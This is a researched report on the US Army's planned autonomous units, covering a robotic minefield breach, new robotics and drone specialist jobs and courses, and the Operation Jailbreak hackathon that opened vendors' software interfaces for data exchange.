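The logistics office presents autonomy as a way to protect soldiers, not to replace them, by relieving them of manual operation on long and dangerous crossings. When a boat sails with nobody aboard, its crew would work ashore. They would still plan the voyage, load the containers, monitor the boat remotely and maintain it between trips. Unloading may need fewer people. In *Redefining logistics*, Jones (2025) describes an experiment in which an uncrewed boat brought a ground robot full of supplies ashore and the robot left the boat on its own.

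### Armoured reconnaissance

Scouts in armoured vehicles travel ahead of the main force to find the enemy and check the route. They also "screen", which means spreading out along the front or side of a force to warn of an attack. Drones now do some of this work, but they often cannot see through a forest canopy or tell whether soft ground will bear a tank, and bad weather can keep them from flying.

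The best argument for sending machines to scout is that human scouts often find the enemy by being shot at. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told The Washington Times (2026) that he wanted "the first thing that the enemy sees" to be American technology instead of American soldiers. An uncrewed vehicle could drive up to a suspected enemy position, or monitor a crossroads by camera all night with its engine off.

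Soldiers in vehicles further back would interpret what it sends. An enemy who expects robots will put out decoys, so someone has to judge whether a tank on the screen is real or plywood. Soldiers would also still question local people and take prisoners. They would make repairs too. Troops from the 1st Cavalry Division, for example, 3D-printed replacement frames for their drones while training in the California desert, according to The Washington Times.

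This unit's equipment is the hardest of the six to picture. The Army has wound down the obvious candidate, the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It now prefers cheap machines, and armour is hard to reconcile with a low price. The unit might end up with many small vehicles that have very little armour.

### Helicopter teams and aerial surveillance

An attack helicopter crew survives by flying low, behind trees and hills, which limits what they can see. From a hover at 15 metres over flat ground, the horizon is about 14 kilometres away. To see further, the pilot has to climb to a height where air defences can detect the helicopter.

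Lawrence reports that the Army wants aviators to use drones' sensors for "over-the-horizon" targeting, and that the pairing of helicopters with drones began at Fort Rucker. The helicopter can stay low while the drone searches from higher up. At 1,000 metres, a drone has a horizon of about 113 kilometres, though its camera would not pick out a vehicle anywhere near that far away. The two pilots would still fly the helicopter and decide whether to shoot. They would also have to manage the drone in an already busy cockpit, so it needs enough autonomy to fly without being steered by hand, or the crew may be worse off than before.

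Demarest notes that American military leaders have for years advocated teaming helicopters with drones, and Apache crews have long been able to receive video from the Army's larger drones. A dedicated unit could give helicopter crews and drone operators regular practice together, which they seldom get when they belong to separate units.

Lawrence's account names the aerial surveillance unit but doesn't describe it. Today soldiers fly the Army's large drones from ground stations and launch small ones by hand. This takes a lot of people, because each drone needs one person to fly it and another to watch the video, most of which shows nothing of interest. Software could fly the search pattern, mark anything that looks like a vehicle, and send up a replacement when a battery runs low. Analysts would review the marked images, and commanders would decide where to look. The gain depends heavily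 on how often the software is wrong, since too many false alarms would leave the analysts as busy as before.

Fort Bragg in North Carolina already has some of the equipment for such units. Demarest photographed a trailer there with drones stacked inside a container called a "Bee Hive", and Sampson's report includes a picture of a drone swarm returning from a mission in an XVIII Airborne Corps exercise in September 2026.

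### Which corps would get which unit

Federal News Network tags its report with Fort Rucker and all four of the active Army's corps (I, III, V and XVIII), so the tags do not indicate which corps would have the units. Lawrence's account does not assign any unit to a corps either.

Some units would fit naturally with particular corps, but these pairings are guesses. I Corps, based in Washington state, is responsible for operations in the Pacific and has the most use for boats. III Corps, at Fort Hood in Texas, is the Army's main armoured corps and includes the 1st Cavalry Division, so armoured reconnaissance would fit there. V Corps, which has its headquarters in Kentucky and a forward headquarters in Poland, could use long-range rockets in a European war, though they would suit the Pacific too. The helicopter teams began at Fort Rucker, a training post, so a unit meant for a corps would probably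 move elsewhere.

A breaching unit could plausibly belong to either of two engineer brigades. At Fort Hood, the 36th Engineer Brigade has trained with robots for reconnaissance, breaching and laying smoke, according to the U.S. Army's *Innovating warfighting*. At Fort Bragg, the 20th Engineer Brigade ran Project Sandhills in August 2026, where soldiers and companies tested cheap autonomous machines side by side.

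### A minefield breach, step by step

The Army has given more detail about what robots would do in breaching than in any other job. The minefield in this example and the plan for crossing it are imaginary, but the demonstrations are real.

An American armoured battalion has to cross a belt of mines 100 metres deep. Enemy soldiers with anti-tank missiles are watching it from a ridge on the far side. Drones have already flown over the minefield to find its edges and look for a weak point. Army doctrine divides the rest of the job into five overlapping tasks.

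| Task | What soldiers do now | Could a machine take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | Fire at the ridge so that the defenders cannot aim | Partly: it could find the defenders, and carry out some attacks that a person has approved |
| Obscure | Put smoke between the ridge and the minefield | Yes, though a person would choose the moment |
| Secure | Hold the ground around the crossing point | Only the watching |
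| Reduce | Blast a lane through the mines, then check and mark it | Most of it |
| Assault | Drive through the lane and take the ridge | Very little, beyond scouting ahead |

The battalion begins by suppressing the ridge. A small robot moves forward, detects a missile team and sends the team's location to the artillery, whose guns may still have ordinary crews. Gibbs calls the robot's job "cueing" fire. In the U.S. Army's account of his office's opening, he lists it with reconnaissance and smoke as jobs for robots in a "fully autonomous breaching operation".

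The next step is to lay smoke, which a quadcopter did in a demonstration that The Washington Times describes. One small drone cannot carry much, so a real breach would need several, or artillery smoke shells as well. Smoke can blind the robots' cameras as well as the enemy's, so the mine-clearing vehicle needs thermal sensors, radar or an accurate fix on its own position.

Securing the crossing is mostly a job for people. Sensors can warn of a counterattack, but tanks and infantry have to stop it.

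To reduce the obstacle, engineers commonly use a line charge, a rope of explosive that a rocket pulls across the minefield. The standard American one holds roughly 800 kilograms of explosive and clears a lane about eight metres wide. Soldiers normally have to tow it up to the mines, in view of the ridge, and fire it from dangerously close. In the same demonstration, an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 vehicle running software from the company Overland AI towed and fired the charge with no soldiers nearby.

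Engineers are testing other ways to do this. During Project Sandhills, soldiers at Fort Bragg detonated a line charge filled with explosive slurry (Allums, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*). A photograph in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) shows GOBLIN, a breaching drone that the 36th Engineer Brigade took to an exercise in California in March 2025. The Army has also started a formal programme, the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability, and selected four contractors for it in July 2026 (John, 2026, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability*). Defense Daily names them as Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI.

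Some mines survive the explosion, so engineers normally send a vehicle with a plough or heavy rollers down the lane to find the ones that are left, then mark the edges so that drivers can stay inside. A robot could do both, but an officer would still have to decide whether the lane is safe enough for a column of crewed tanks, relying on the robot's report.

Soldiers still carry out the assault. *Innovating warfighting* argues that machines should breach the obstacle so that soldiers survive to do the fighting that needs their judgement.

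Taking people out of the lane also changes the earlier tasks. Suppression and smoke mainly protect the engineers while they work. If robots do that work, a commander with spare robots can accept thinner smoke or start before every missile team on the ridge is under fire. But a line-charge vehicle that breaks down in an eight-metre lane blocks it, and unless another robot can drag it clear, soldiers have to go into the minefield to move it.

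## Who will operate and maintain the machines?

Machines without crews still need a lot of people to support them. If a small quadcopter can fly for 30 minutes on one battery, watching a road continuously takes 48 charged batteries a day. Software can fly every flight, but soldiers have to charge the batteries, carry them to the launch site, fit them, and move the site before the enemy finds it.

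Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, saw drone operators' work change while he was a battalion operations officer in the 82nd Airborne Division, deployed under US Central Command. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he writes that one computer at a launch site could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once. A brigade could have hundreds of feeds and even more objects flagged by software. Soldiers who used to steer one drone now spend their time checking whether flagged objects are real, deciding which feeds get the limited network capacity, and passing the results to someone who can act on them.

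Other work increases too. Before a launch, someone has to plan where each machine may go, which aircraft will be in the same airspace, and what the machine should do if it loses contact. When the enemy jams a radio link, someone has to change frequencies or put a relay on a hill. If the enemy starts hiding vehicles under a new kind of netting, the recognition software may fail to detect them. A soldier then has to load a new version onto every machine and check that everything else still works. Buying cheap machines in bulk also means more of them to unpack, set up and repair.

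Gibbs, the head of the autonomy office, said at its opening that the aim was to reduce soldiers' "cognitive load", according to the U.S. Army account. The load may fall for soldiers who no longer have to steer, but Ziller's experience suggests it could easily rise for whoever watches the feeds.

### The robotics technician (390A)

The Army is creating specialists at two levels to operate and maintain the machines. The senior specialist is a warrant officer called a robotics technician integrator, or 390A. Warrant officers usually stay in one technical field for their whole career, while commissioned officers change jobs every few years. According to the U.S. Army, new warrant officers graduate from a candidate school as Warrant Officer 1, the lowest of five grades, and then take a basic course in their speciality.

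Army special operations forces developed the job. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Michael Updike, who designed the programme, said in an interview for *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators* (Lawrence, 2026) that the idea dated from 2022. He said that headquarters from brigade level up did not understand how to fit robots into their operations. Another senior warrant officer, Jerry Brown, rejected giving the task to someone on each twelve-soldier Special Forces team, saying that the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*).

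Applicants had to be serving in special operations units already. According to Soldier Systems' *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS*, the 2025 call was open to enlisted soldiers of any rank and speciality and to some officers and warrant officers. They needed a Secret clearance and had to commit to a three-year tour, but they did not have to be qualified Special Forces soldiers. Updike's screeners then interviewed them, assessed them psychologically, reviewed their files several times and tested them on basic coding, software and robotics. One successful candidate told Lawrence that he had nearly two decades of experience with drones and still wasn't sure he would get in.

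The course lasts 19 weeks. Students write code and work with ground robots, quadcopters, fixed-wing drones, sensors and jamming equipment. They link machines through mesh networks, in which each machine passes on the others' signals. They also build drones that find their way without GPS or a radio link. In the final exercise, they design, 3D-print and program a new robotic system under field conditions, according to Slayton (2026), in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space*.

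Any drone that the Army's new robotics technicians learn on may be obsolete within a year or two. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation* (Tucker, 2026), the head of Special Forces training says that autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. A robotics technician, or 390A, is supposed to advise a brigade or Special Forces group commander on what robots can do for a given operation, then adapt or build whatever is missing.

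The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg on 2 October 2026, the day after Telle signed his memo. Slayton wrote that they would start in special operations units. Lawrence doesn't say how many will go to the experimental units that FASCOM supports, or when. At least one of the ten has stayed to teach the next class, so at most nine are available for other work.

It's also unclear how fast the job will spread. General LaNeve said in the Army's press release that "we are scaling this across the Army". A special operations spokesman, Major George Wasickanin, was more cautious and told Lawrence that the programme remained within special operations for now and might expand. The plan in 2024 was to begin with serving soldiers and admit new recruits later, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS*. (MOS, or military occupational specialty, is the Army's term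 for a job code.)

Special operations forces also run a similarly named course, the Robotics and Technology Integrators Course. Its first class graduated in May, according to Wasickanin's *Forging Overmatch* (2026), so reports of "integrators" graduating before October are about that course, not the 390A. Commissioned officers have a related career field for artificial intelligence, 49B, whose tasks include fielding and managing battlefield robots, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*.

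### The drone specialist (15X)

Enlisted soldiers do most of the daily flying and repair. The 15X, or tactical uncrewed aircraft system specialist, merges two older jobs, the drone operator (15W) and the drone repairer (15E). *Maj. Gen. Gill outlines Army Aviation transformation at AUSA Luncheon* (Herlick, 2026) reports that training began in January 2026. Soldiers in the old jobs had until October to recertify.

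The merger of the operator and mechanic jobs follows from the drones' smaller size. The Army used to rely on the Shadow, a catapult-launched drone complicated enough to need separate operators and mechanics. It has since retired the Shadow, and one soldier can fly and maintain most of the small drones now in use (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

The 15-week course is at Fort Huachuca in Arizona. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) describes students learning to assemble, fix and fly drones of several sizes, by day and night, against soldiers playing the enemy. The variety of drones makes the training harder, and Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs it, compared the task to teaching a recruit to shoot thirty different weapons instead of one rifle. He wants graduates who can learn an unfamiliar drone in a few hours.

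The course covers small drones but concentrates on large ones that fly long distances. Gourgues's priority is what the Pentagon calls Group 3, drones weighing up to about 600 kilograms. This focus is slightly at odds with the reason for the merger, because a single soldier is least likely to master both jobs on the largest drones.

Graduates may join an infantry or armoured brigade, support a single squad, or advise a commander. They no longer need the medical examination that aircrew take, but they must keep up physically with infantry. *Aviation Senior Leader Forum 2026* (Morris, 2026) reports that Major General Clair Gill, who commands the aviation centre at Fort Rucker, expects them to spend much of their time training other soldiers and advising commanders. That work overlaps with the 390A's, but the 390A works for a brigade or higher headquarters, deals with ground robots as well as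 aircraft, and builds new systems.

### Fort Rucker's new title

LaNeve's designation of Fort Rucker, Alabama, as the "UAS Autonomy Center of Excellence" mostly adds to the post's existing work. The aviation centre there trains pilots and is also in charge of training drone soldiers, which it does at Fort Huachuca, according to the U.S. Army's *T2COM CG Highlights Transformation at Fort Rucker’s Aviation Leaders Forum*. The October announcement did not move the drone school to Alabama.

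Fort Rucker does have some drone training of its own. In October 2025 it opened the Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course, which Herlick describes as a course to create expert drone operators. LaNeve said the post was chosen because it can bring experienced soldiers and commercial technology together for realistic tests. Knowles (2026) says in *'Beating heart of Army Aviation'* that the new mission will build on the testing there and on the pairing of helicopters with drones. For example, a company could try a new autopilot on a range where helicopter crews are also flying and hear from them the same day what went wrong.

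Politics may have helped Fort Rucker get the designation. Alabama senator Katie Britt wrote to the Army in 2024 asking it to consider the base for its drone mission, and led another letter in December 2025 asking for a drone centre of excellence there. She also backed a provision in the annual defence bill that required the Army to brief Congress on where it would base drone work. Knowles reports no new money, staff or courses with the designation.

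Even the scope of the centre is uncertain. Lawrence gives its title as "UAS Autonomy", which would limit it to aircraft, but Knowles writes "UAS and Autonomy", which could include ground robots and boats. An aviation post would be an unusual place to write manuals for ground vehicles, such as those that clear mines.

### The leader course at Fort Benning

At Fort Benning, Georgia, where the Army trains its infantry and armour, it is also teaching the people who will give the robots their tasks. The first pilot of the Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course began there on 10 February 2026. The course is for officers from first lieutenant to major and for senior sergeants, and runs five days a week for three weeks. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, reports that the Army planned three pilots by the end of September.

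The first week is mostly about ground robots. It ends with an exercise in which each student commands an infantry company with robots attached, while an instructor plays an enemy who reacts to the student's plan. In the second week, students learn what small drones can and cannot do, how to allocate radio frequencies, and how terrain and weather affect the machines. They then plan a defence as the commander of an armoured company. The third week covers leadership and ethics and finishes with an attack.

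The course lasts fifteen days, which is too short to train technicians. Students watch demonstrations and try a drone simulator, but they mainly practice planning. A captain who has taken the course should know, for instance, not to base an attack on drones when high winds are forecast.

Captain Alison Darby, the course director, said she wanted leaders who would soon return to units likely to have robots at company, battalion or brigade level. But FASCOM's first units are meant for corps, where many staff officers are lieutenant colonels or colonels, too senior for this course.

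### Trained and needed

| Speciality or course | Trained | Number the Army says it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 15X | More than 250 by the end of August 2026; 770 expected by the end of the year | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| 390A | 10 by 2 October 2026 | No published figure |
| Fort Benning leader course | No published figure | No published figure |

Of the three, only the 15X allows a comparison. The figure of 770 looks ambitious. The first classes can't have finished much before May, so the school produced about 250 graduates in roughly four months and would need to produce about 520 more in the next four. Gourgues may be counting some experienced soldiers who recertify without taking the whole course.

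If the school did reach 770 and kept up that rate every year, it would pass 2,000 around August 2028, just before the deadline for fielding the Army's priority systems, and reach 3,000 late in 2029. That assumes nobody leaves. Both targets also predate Telle's order for more drone specialist positions. The school has enough recruits, but Gourgues told Nieberg that he was filling every bed in the barracks and that his limit was "infrastructure".

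No target is available for the number of 390A technicians, so the need can only be roughly calculated. Training one for each of the active Army's thirty or so combat brigades would take three more classes of ten, or a little over a year if the classes ran back to back. The experimental units, Special Forces groups and higher headquarters would also need technicians. Larger classes would help, but the first ten students came from a small pool of people with unusual experience, and the Army may struggle to find hundreds more like them.

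Some of the new positions could replace positions in crewed aviation. The aviation branch is giving up more than 6,500 authorised positions in a wider restructuring. Most were vacant, and Morris says about 1,600 soldiers are affected. The Army has not said how many of those positions, if any, will become 15X jobs.

### Whether training keeps pace with purchases

Ziller argues in his Modern War Institute essay that the Army's spending on drones is accelerating while its personnel system has changed comparatively little, and that getting the machines is no longer the hardest part. In many units, soldiers fly drones on top of another job. Ziller wants a separate drone career within the infantry and armour branches, modelled on mortar crews, who are specialists but belong permanently to the unit they support.

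Gourgues's account is the closest thing to an Army answer to Ziller, although he did not give it as a reply. His instructors revise the course for every class. One staff member follows public reports of how drones are being used, and when a new type appears, such as one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the school can buy it and show it to students within a week or two. He argues that the 15X should stay in the aviation branch because large drones share the sky with helicopters and jets, so their operators need to know about air traffic control and weather.

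Ziller agrees that the large Group 3 drones should be left to aviation soldiers. His complaint is about the small drones that companies and battalions use every day. Gourgues points out that a soldier doesn't have to be a 15X to fly those. He means this as reassurance, but it also leaves much of the small-drone flying as an extra duty, which Ziller thinks will fail.

The U.S. Army says it also lets some units practise before the equipment formally arrives, as the 36th Engineer Brigade has done at Fort Hood. These trials help the brigades that get them, but other units may not see a machine until it is delivered.

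The Army is further behind in preparing soldiers to operate and maintain ground robots and boats. The 15X course is about aircraft, although its instructors have debated adding more robotics, and the October memo did not expand any enlisted speciality for machines on land or water. Yet most of the six planned units depend on such machines. Ordinary mechanics can repair an engine or a track, but if a mine-clearing vehicle's navigation software fails, the unit may have to wait for one of the few 390As or call the manufacturer.

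## How did Operation Jailbreak get rival companies' systems to exchange data?

Most of the planned autonomous units will need machines from several companies to exchange data. The Army worked on this problem from May to late August 2026 in Operation Jailbreak, a hackathon (an event where programmers work intensively on a shared problem for a short time). It had two main events, the first at Fort Carson, Colorado. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) presents the hackathon as the background to the October meeting.

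Operation Jailbreak is named after jailbreaking a phone, which means removing limits set by its maker so that the owner can install unauthorised software, as Danfelt (2026) explains in *CSC2 ‘Breaks Out’ at Historic Army Hackathon, Operation Jailbreak*. At Fort Carson, the companies removed the limits on their own products by opening the interfaces, the points where other software can exchange data with them.

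Ceder writes that the Army asked companies to break into each other's networks, but the engineers who took part describe a more cooperative effort. In *What Operation Jailbreak Taught Me About the Future of Drone Defense*, Levi Miller (2026) recalls helping a Lockheed Martin team connect to products made by his company, Fortem Technologies.

### Eight or nine screens

In many Army command posts, soldiers gathered data by hand from eight or nine screens, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026). Suppose a radar detects an attack drone, but the weapon that could shoot it down runs on another company's software. A soldier has to read the drone's position off one screen and type it into another. If that takes 30 seconds, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour will have moved 1.5 kilometres.

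Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, compared the situation to a house where every appliance needs its own adaptor. He said soldiers had become the adaptors, which is "really rough if you're cold, tired, wet and hungry".

In DefenseScoop's report *Operation Jailbreak*, he put much of the blame on the Army. He argued that it was often the only customer for these products and for decades never seriously required them to work together, so companies had little reason to make them do so. When the Army did need to connect two products, it paid for a custom link. Levi Miller describes such links as expensive, slow and fragile, because engineers had to start again whenever something changed.

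Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army, decided to act after a trip to Romania and Germany in April. On the trip he heard a complaint that an American counter-drone system could not connect to an American radar, according to Traders Union's *U.S. Army pushes AI weapons integration through Operation Jailbreak*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting. In Germany, Ukrainian troops who had come to train with US forces showed their command systems to him and General Christopher Donahue, the Army's commander in Europe. Driscoll said in the Washington Examiner's *Army’s effort to ‘jailbreak’ systems already reaching troops overseas* (2026) that the American systems were "just not as integrated".

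He was impressed by Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines information from many battlefield sources into one picture, updated in real time. Ukraine achieved this partly through a simple rule described in the U.S. Army's *Army and defense sector announce, 'Right to Integrate' hackathon sprint* (2026). Any company that wants its product on the network must expose its application programming interface (API), the published rules by which one program exchanges data with another.

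The Army's version of this rule is called Right to Integrate (R2I), and Operation Jailbreak was its first big event. The rule is probably harder to apply in the United States than in Ukraine. Ukraine built much of its drone force during the war, while some American equipment uses designs and message formats from the 1980s.

The war with Iran made the problem urgent. An Iranian drone strike in Kuwait killed six American service members early in the war, and the Army rushed tens of thousands of new drone interceptors into the field. Those interceptors needed tracking data from radars the Army already owned.

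### How a product got "jailbroken"

Driscoll began by phoning the leaders of nine companies within about 24 hours. He thought they faced a "first-mover problem". A company that opened its products alone would make it easier for customers to swap in a rival's parts, and would get nothing in return. If all of them agreed at almost the same time, none would have to take that risk. Driscoll had once said he would count it a success if one of the big contractors went out of business, but on some of the calls he conceded that the Army deserved a lot of the blame he had put on them.

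Each company signed a statement promising to take part "at no cost to the Army" and to send technical staff with authority to support the work. Without that authority, engineers would have had to ask head office before sharing documents and couldn't have done much in a few weeks. Companies could not send sales or business development staff.

The engineers then documented their interfaces. In *Operation Jailbreak and What Comes Next for Defense Integration*, Bowman (2026), chief technology officer of the drone maker AeroVironment, lists the types his company had to cover. One handles single requests, such as asking for a drone's status. Another keeps a channel open so that the drone can report continuously. A third packs data into compact messages for uses where delay matters. Each interface came with a formal specification that other companies' software could use directly, without a private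 project between the two firms.

Companies published these documents in the API Marketplace, a catalogue of interfaces that the Army opened on 6 May. It is separate from the Army's marketplace for drones and counter-drone equipment, planned for June with Britain, Romania and Poland among the first partners.

Testing took place on the Army's network in areas called "validation zones", with vehicles and other large equipment parked in a nearby motor pool. Cyber specialists, lawyers and soldiers who write software were there to deal with problems as they came up. Levi Miller lists four things a product had to demonstrate, and DroneLife's *MatrixSpace Validated in U.S. Army's Operation Jailbreak Integration Sprint* (2026) gives the same four for a portable radar. The table applies them to an imaginary radar.

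| Requirement | What the radar and its maker must do | Question still open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe every message the radar sends and every command it accepts | Will the description still be right after the next software update? |
| Heartbeat | Send a short signal at regular intervals to show that the radar is connected | Does the link survive jamming? |
| Data streaming | Send the positions of detected objects continuously | Are they accurate, and do they arrive in time during a large attack? |
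| Asset control | Obey a command from other software, such as an order to search a different area | Could an intruder send the same command? |

Much of the work involved connecting products to Lattice, command-and-control software from the defence technology company Anduril. Command and control is the Army's term for the people, software and networks through which commanders see the situation and give orders. Lattice was the main entry point to a new Army air defence system, the Integrated Battle Command System-Maneuver.

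After Fort Carson, the Army planned to test the connected products more rigorously at its software laboratories in Huntsville, Alabama, and at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Finished updates would go to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

### What the engineers connected

Some of the links connected equipment that an air defence unit would want to use together. Fortem passed with both a radar and an interceptor drone. AeroVironment took four days to connect its Switchblade 400, a loitering munition, to the Army's air defence system. Danfelt reports that on 6 June the Army's own software for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards connected to Lattice, adding warnings and predictions of where a hazard would spread.

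The most eye-catching result was a pair of wheeled anti-drone robots, one carrying a radar to find drones and the other a machine-gun turret to shoot them down. Two of the chief executives involved told DefenseScoop that six companies assembled the pair in about two days (*Two days, one drone killer*, 2026). AZAK supplied the vehicles, Allen Control Systems the turret, Leonardo DRS the radar and Havoc the self-driving software. Picogrid connected the parts, and Lattice ran the combined system.

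Some of the preparation came before the two days. AZAK's chief executive, Ben Meager, had wanted that turret for more than a year, had already made drawings of it mounted on his vehicle, and deliberately parked next to it. DefenseScoop describes the robots driving around the car park but does not report that they shot anything down. AZAK and Havoc have since agreed to produce the robots jointly, but when DefenseScoop asked about a purchase, the Army had nothing to announce.

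Less dramatic links may save soldiers more time. According to *Connecting Soldiers to Army Business Systems* (Dietz, 2026), a soldier ordering a vehicle part previously had to return to a command centre, log in to a large logistics system, and enter the part's name, its number and the unit's address code. At Fort Carson, soldiers could check stock and request a part from a device in the field. The logistics officials who watched wanted later events to include working offline, which a unit near the front would often need to do. One official also noticed that several apps might be doing the same job.

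### The counts and the dates

According to the Army's main account, published on 31 May, Operation Jailbreak involved about 600 participants, more than 50 companies and "more than 74" newly opened capabilities, though the last figure appears elsewhere in the account as "more than 70". Driscoll called the event the "largest hackathon in human history", which is doubtful because civilian hackathons have drawn thousands of people. Levi Miller's claim that it was the largest in the Army's history is easier to believe.

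Counts of the companies involved differ mainly because more kept arriving. DefenseScoop names nine that answered Driscoll's first calls, and the Army's 5 May announcement lists those nine plus Leidos. About 20 companies had engineers there in the first days. By early June, DroneLife was reporting 55.

The number of capabilities is harder to interpret because the Army did not define "capability". Fortem's radar and interceptor could count as one capability or two. The final total was probably higher than the published one, since the chemical hazard software was added a week after the Army gave its figure.

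Accounts of the dates conflict more seriously. MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First Jailbroken Defense Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the first event started on 7 May and was due to end on 6 June, a little over four weeks, but the Army called it a three-week hackathon. Levi Miller arrived on 19 May and planned to stay until 10 June. Dietz gives 1 to 19 May, which would mean it started before the Army announced it. He also describes it as a 4th Infantry Division exercise. The division was holding a large exercise of its own around Fort Carson that month, so he may have mixed up the two. MeriTalk's dates fit best with the other evidence, including the hazard software's connection on 6 June.

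### Why a common interface saves work

If every system needs its own link to every other system, the number of links grows much faster than the number of systems. Each of n systems links to n − 1 others, and each link joins two systems, so there are n(n − 1)/2 links. Connecting 74 systems this way takes 74 × 73 / 2 = 2,701 links. If all 74 use one common interface instead, each needs a single adapter, so engineers write 74 adapters. Adding a 75th system then takes one more adapter instead of 74 more links.

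As a rough estimate, at AeroVironment's pace of four days per adapter, one team would need 296 days to write 74 adapters. Writing 2,701 direct links at the same pace would take almost 30 years. Companies can also write their own adapters at the same time, whereas every direct link needs two companies to cooperate.

The real saving is smaller, because nobody would build all 2,701 links. A sensor for nerve gas doesn't need to exchange data with a truck's spare-parts list. If each system needed to connect to only four others, 148 links would be enough, which is twice the number of adapters.

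The calculation also leaves out the work of designing and maintaining the common interface and settling arguments about what it should include. If the interface has no field for something a new radar can measure, that information is lost, and a major change to the interface could mean revising all 74 adapters. When a shared hub fails, every connection through it fails too.

Publishing an API does not by itself create a common interface. If 74 companies publish 74 different sets of rules, someone still has to translate between them. Data in the same format can also conflict. If two radars' clocks are one second apart, they will report positions 50 metres apart for a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour, and the software has to work out whether there are one or two drones.

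### The second event

Levi Miller wrote in June that the Army had planned the next event before the first one ended, and that the next event aimed to get jailbroken systems deployed and working within 30 days. This was a harder goal than connecting systems, which had been the focus of the first event. Companies that passed at Fort Carson seem to have gained a route into the next event. Latent AI (2026), whose software recognises objects in sensor data, announced in July that it had met all four requirements and that this had earned it "a path to a future sprint".

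The August event may have taken place in Tampa, Florida. Aviation Week's *The Pentagon's Silo Problem Has a Fix* describes an Army test there of air defence equipment with open interfaces, in terms favourable to SNC, one of the suppliers. Tampa would suit an event about getting equipment to Central Command's forces because the command has its headquarters there, but the link to Operation Jailbreak is a guess. The plans had also changed by August. Dietz expected monthly events ending with the Army's Project Convergence exercise in July, whereas Ceder counts two major events and an August finish.

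Afterward, the Army announced that the effort had "dismantled longstanding system silos" and proved that equipment from different companies could exchange real-time data "seamlessly". The parts of the announcement that Ceder quotes include no figures from August, so the 74 capabilities from May remain the most specific result.

### How well the claim of success holds up

The evidence supports a limited version of the Army's claim. Competing companies connected their products in days or weeks, and several independently describe passing the same four checks. Most of this testimony comes from companies with products to sell, but they are unlikely to have invented it when so many rivals were present and could contradict them.

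Earlier work partly explains the speed. MatrixSpace, which makes the portable radar, had already done much of the necessary work for Project Flytrap 5.0, another Army counter-drone event. Fortem's products were already connected to other systems in Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and AeroVironment had designed its software to be open. A company with an old, closed product would presumably take longer than four days. The Army published the number of products that passed, but not how many failed or how much help the products needed.

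The word "seamlessly" is harder to justify. Passing the four checks showed that a product could connect and respond in the Army's test environment, but the Army did not publish how long messages took to arrive, how many objects the combined system could track at once, or how often connections dropped.

Driscoll said on 28 May that the Army would send most of the updates to Central Command within 30 days, and that if it didn't, "we are failing". If the count began that day, the deadline was 27 June. Alex Miller told reporters at the same briefing that the first updates had already gone out. MeriTalk quotes him as saying the Army had sent "a couple of patches", though some headlines implied that the work was finished. Miller added that, with the fighting largely paused, none of the updated systems had been used offensively. That leaves open whether anyone had used them for defence, which is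 the main purpose of counter-drone equipment.

Laboratory testing made the deadline harder to meet. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army pushes open-API architecture in Fort Carson hackathon* reports that delivery depended on testing and validation, so the laboratories had about a month to check most of 74 products. The Army has not published how many updates arrived in time. In an article published three days before the deadline, Levi Miller described deployment within 30 days as the goal of the next event, which suggests that much of the work remained. On 1 July Danfelt still described the laboratory tests as planned, but her wording is almost identical to the Army's May account, so her article may have been out of date.

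The Army may also still depend on a single supplier. Levi Miller was most impressed that the Army owns the layer between the products and the command software. If it replaced Lattice, he argues, the companies' work would survive. This would be a large improvement on custom links. But MatrixSpace, Latent AI and the hazard software team all describe connecting to Lattice itself, and none reports trying the same connection with a competing program. Until someone makes that switch, Anduril has a strong position, because its rivals have spent time making their products work with its software.

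### Trade secrets, unpaid work and security

Some companies worried about giving away intellectual property. Captain Alexander Crosby, who helped run the event, said opening up was "uncomfortable for some". Zach Kramer, who leads Anduril's command software business, replied that the Army was only asking for a common way to exchange data. Competitors would learn how a radar reports a drone's position, for example, but not how it distinguishes the drone from birds and clutter.

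That is a good answer for most products, but an interface's full list of commands shows what a product can do, and engineers who work next to it for three weeks will see how well it does it. Kramer's company also had less to fear than most, since the others were connecting to its software. When DefenseScoop asked how the Army would stop companies from taking each other's ideas, a spokesperson acknowledged the question but did not answer by the deadline.

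The companies also worked for nothing. If all 600 participants had stayed for three weeks, they would have put in about 35 years of work between them, although some were soldiers and officials paid by the government. Companies that depend on Army contracts were under fairly strong pressure to open their interfaces, although Alex Miller said of the companies' reasons for coming, "There's no stick, it was all carrot." Miller had said in the May announcement that companies which kept their interfaces closed could not join the Army's "ecosystem", and that this would be "especially true for autonomous systems". Brent Ingraham, the assistant secretary for acquisition, expects future contracts to require documented APIs. One engineer at Fort Carson admitted to a "fear of being left behind".

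The Army's better argument is that companies benefit from opening their systems. Because they all do it at once, no single firm carries the whole burden, and a small firm can offer one good sensor without building the rest of the system. But the small firm still has to spare engineers, which is harder for a company of 30 people than for Boeing.

Security is the most serious of the three worries. Asset control lets outside software send commands to a machine, and some of these machines are weapons. An intruder in the shared network might be able to send commands too, or send false positions to every system on it. When the systems were separate, a break-in at one did not automatically give access to the others.

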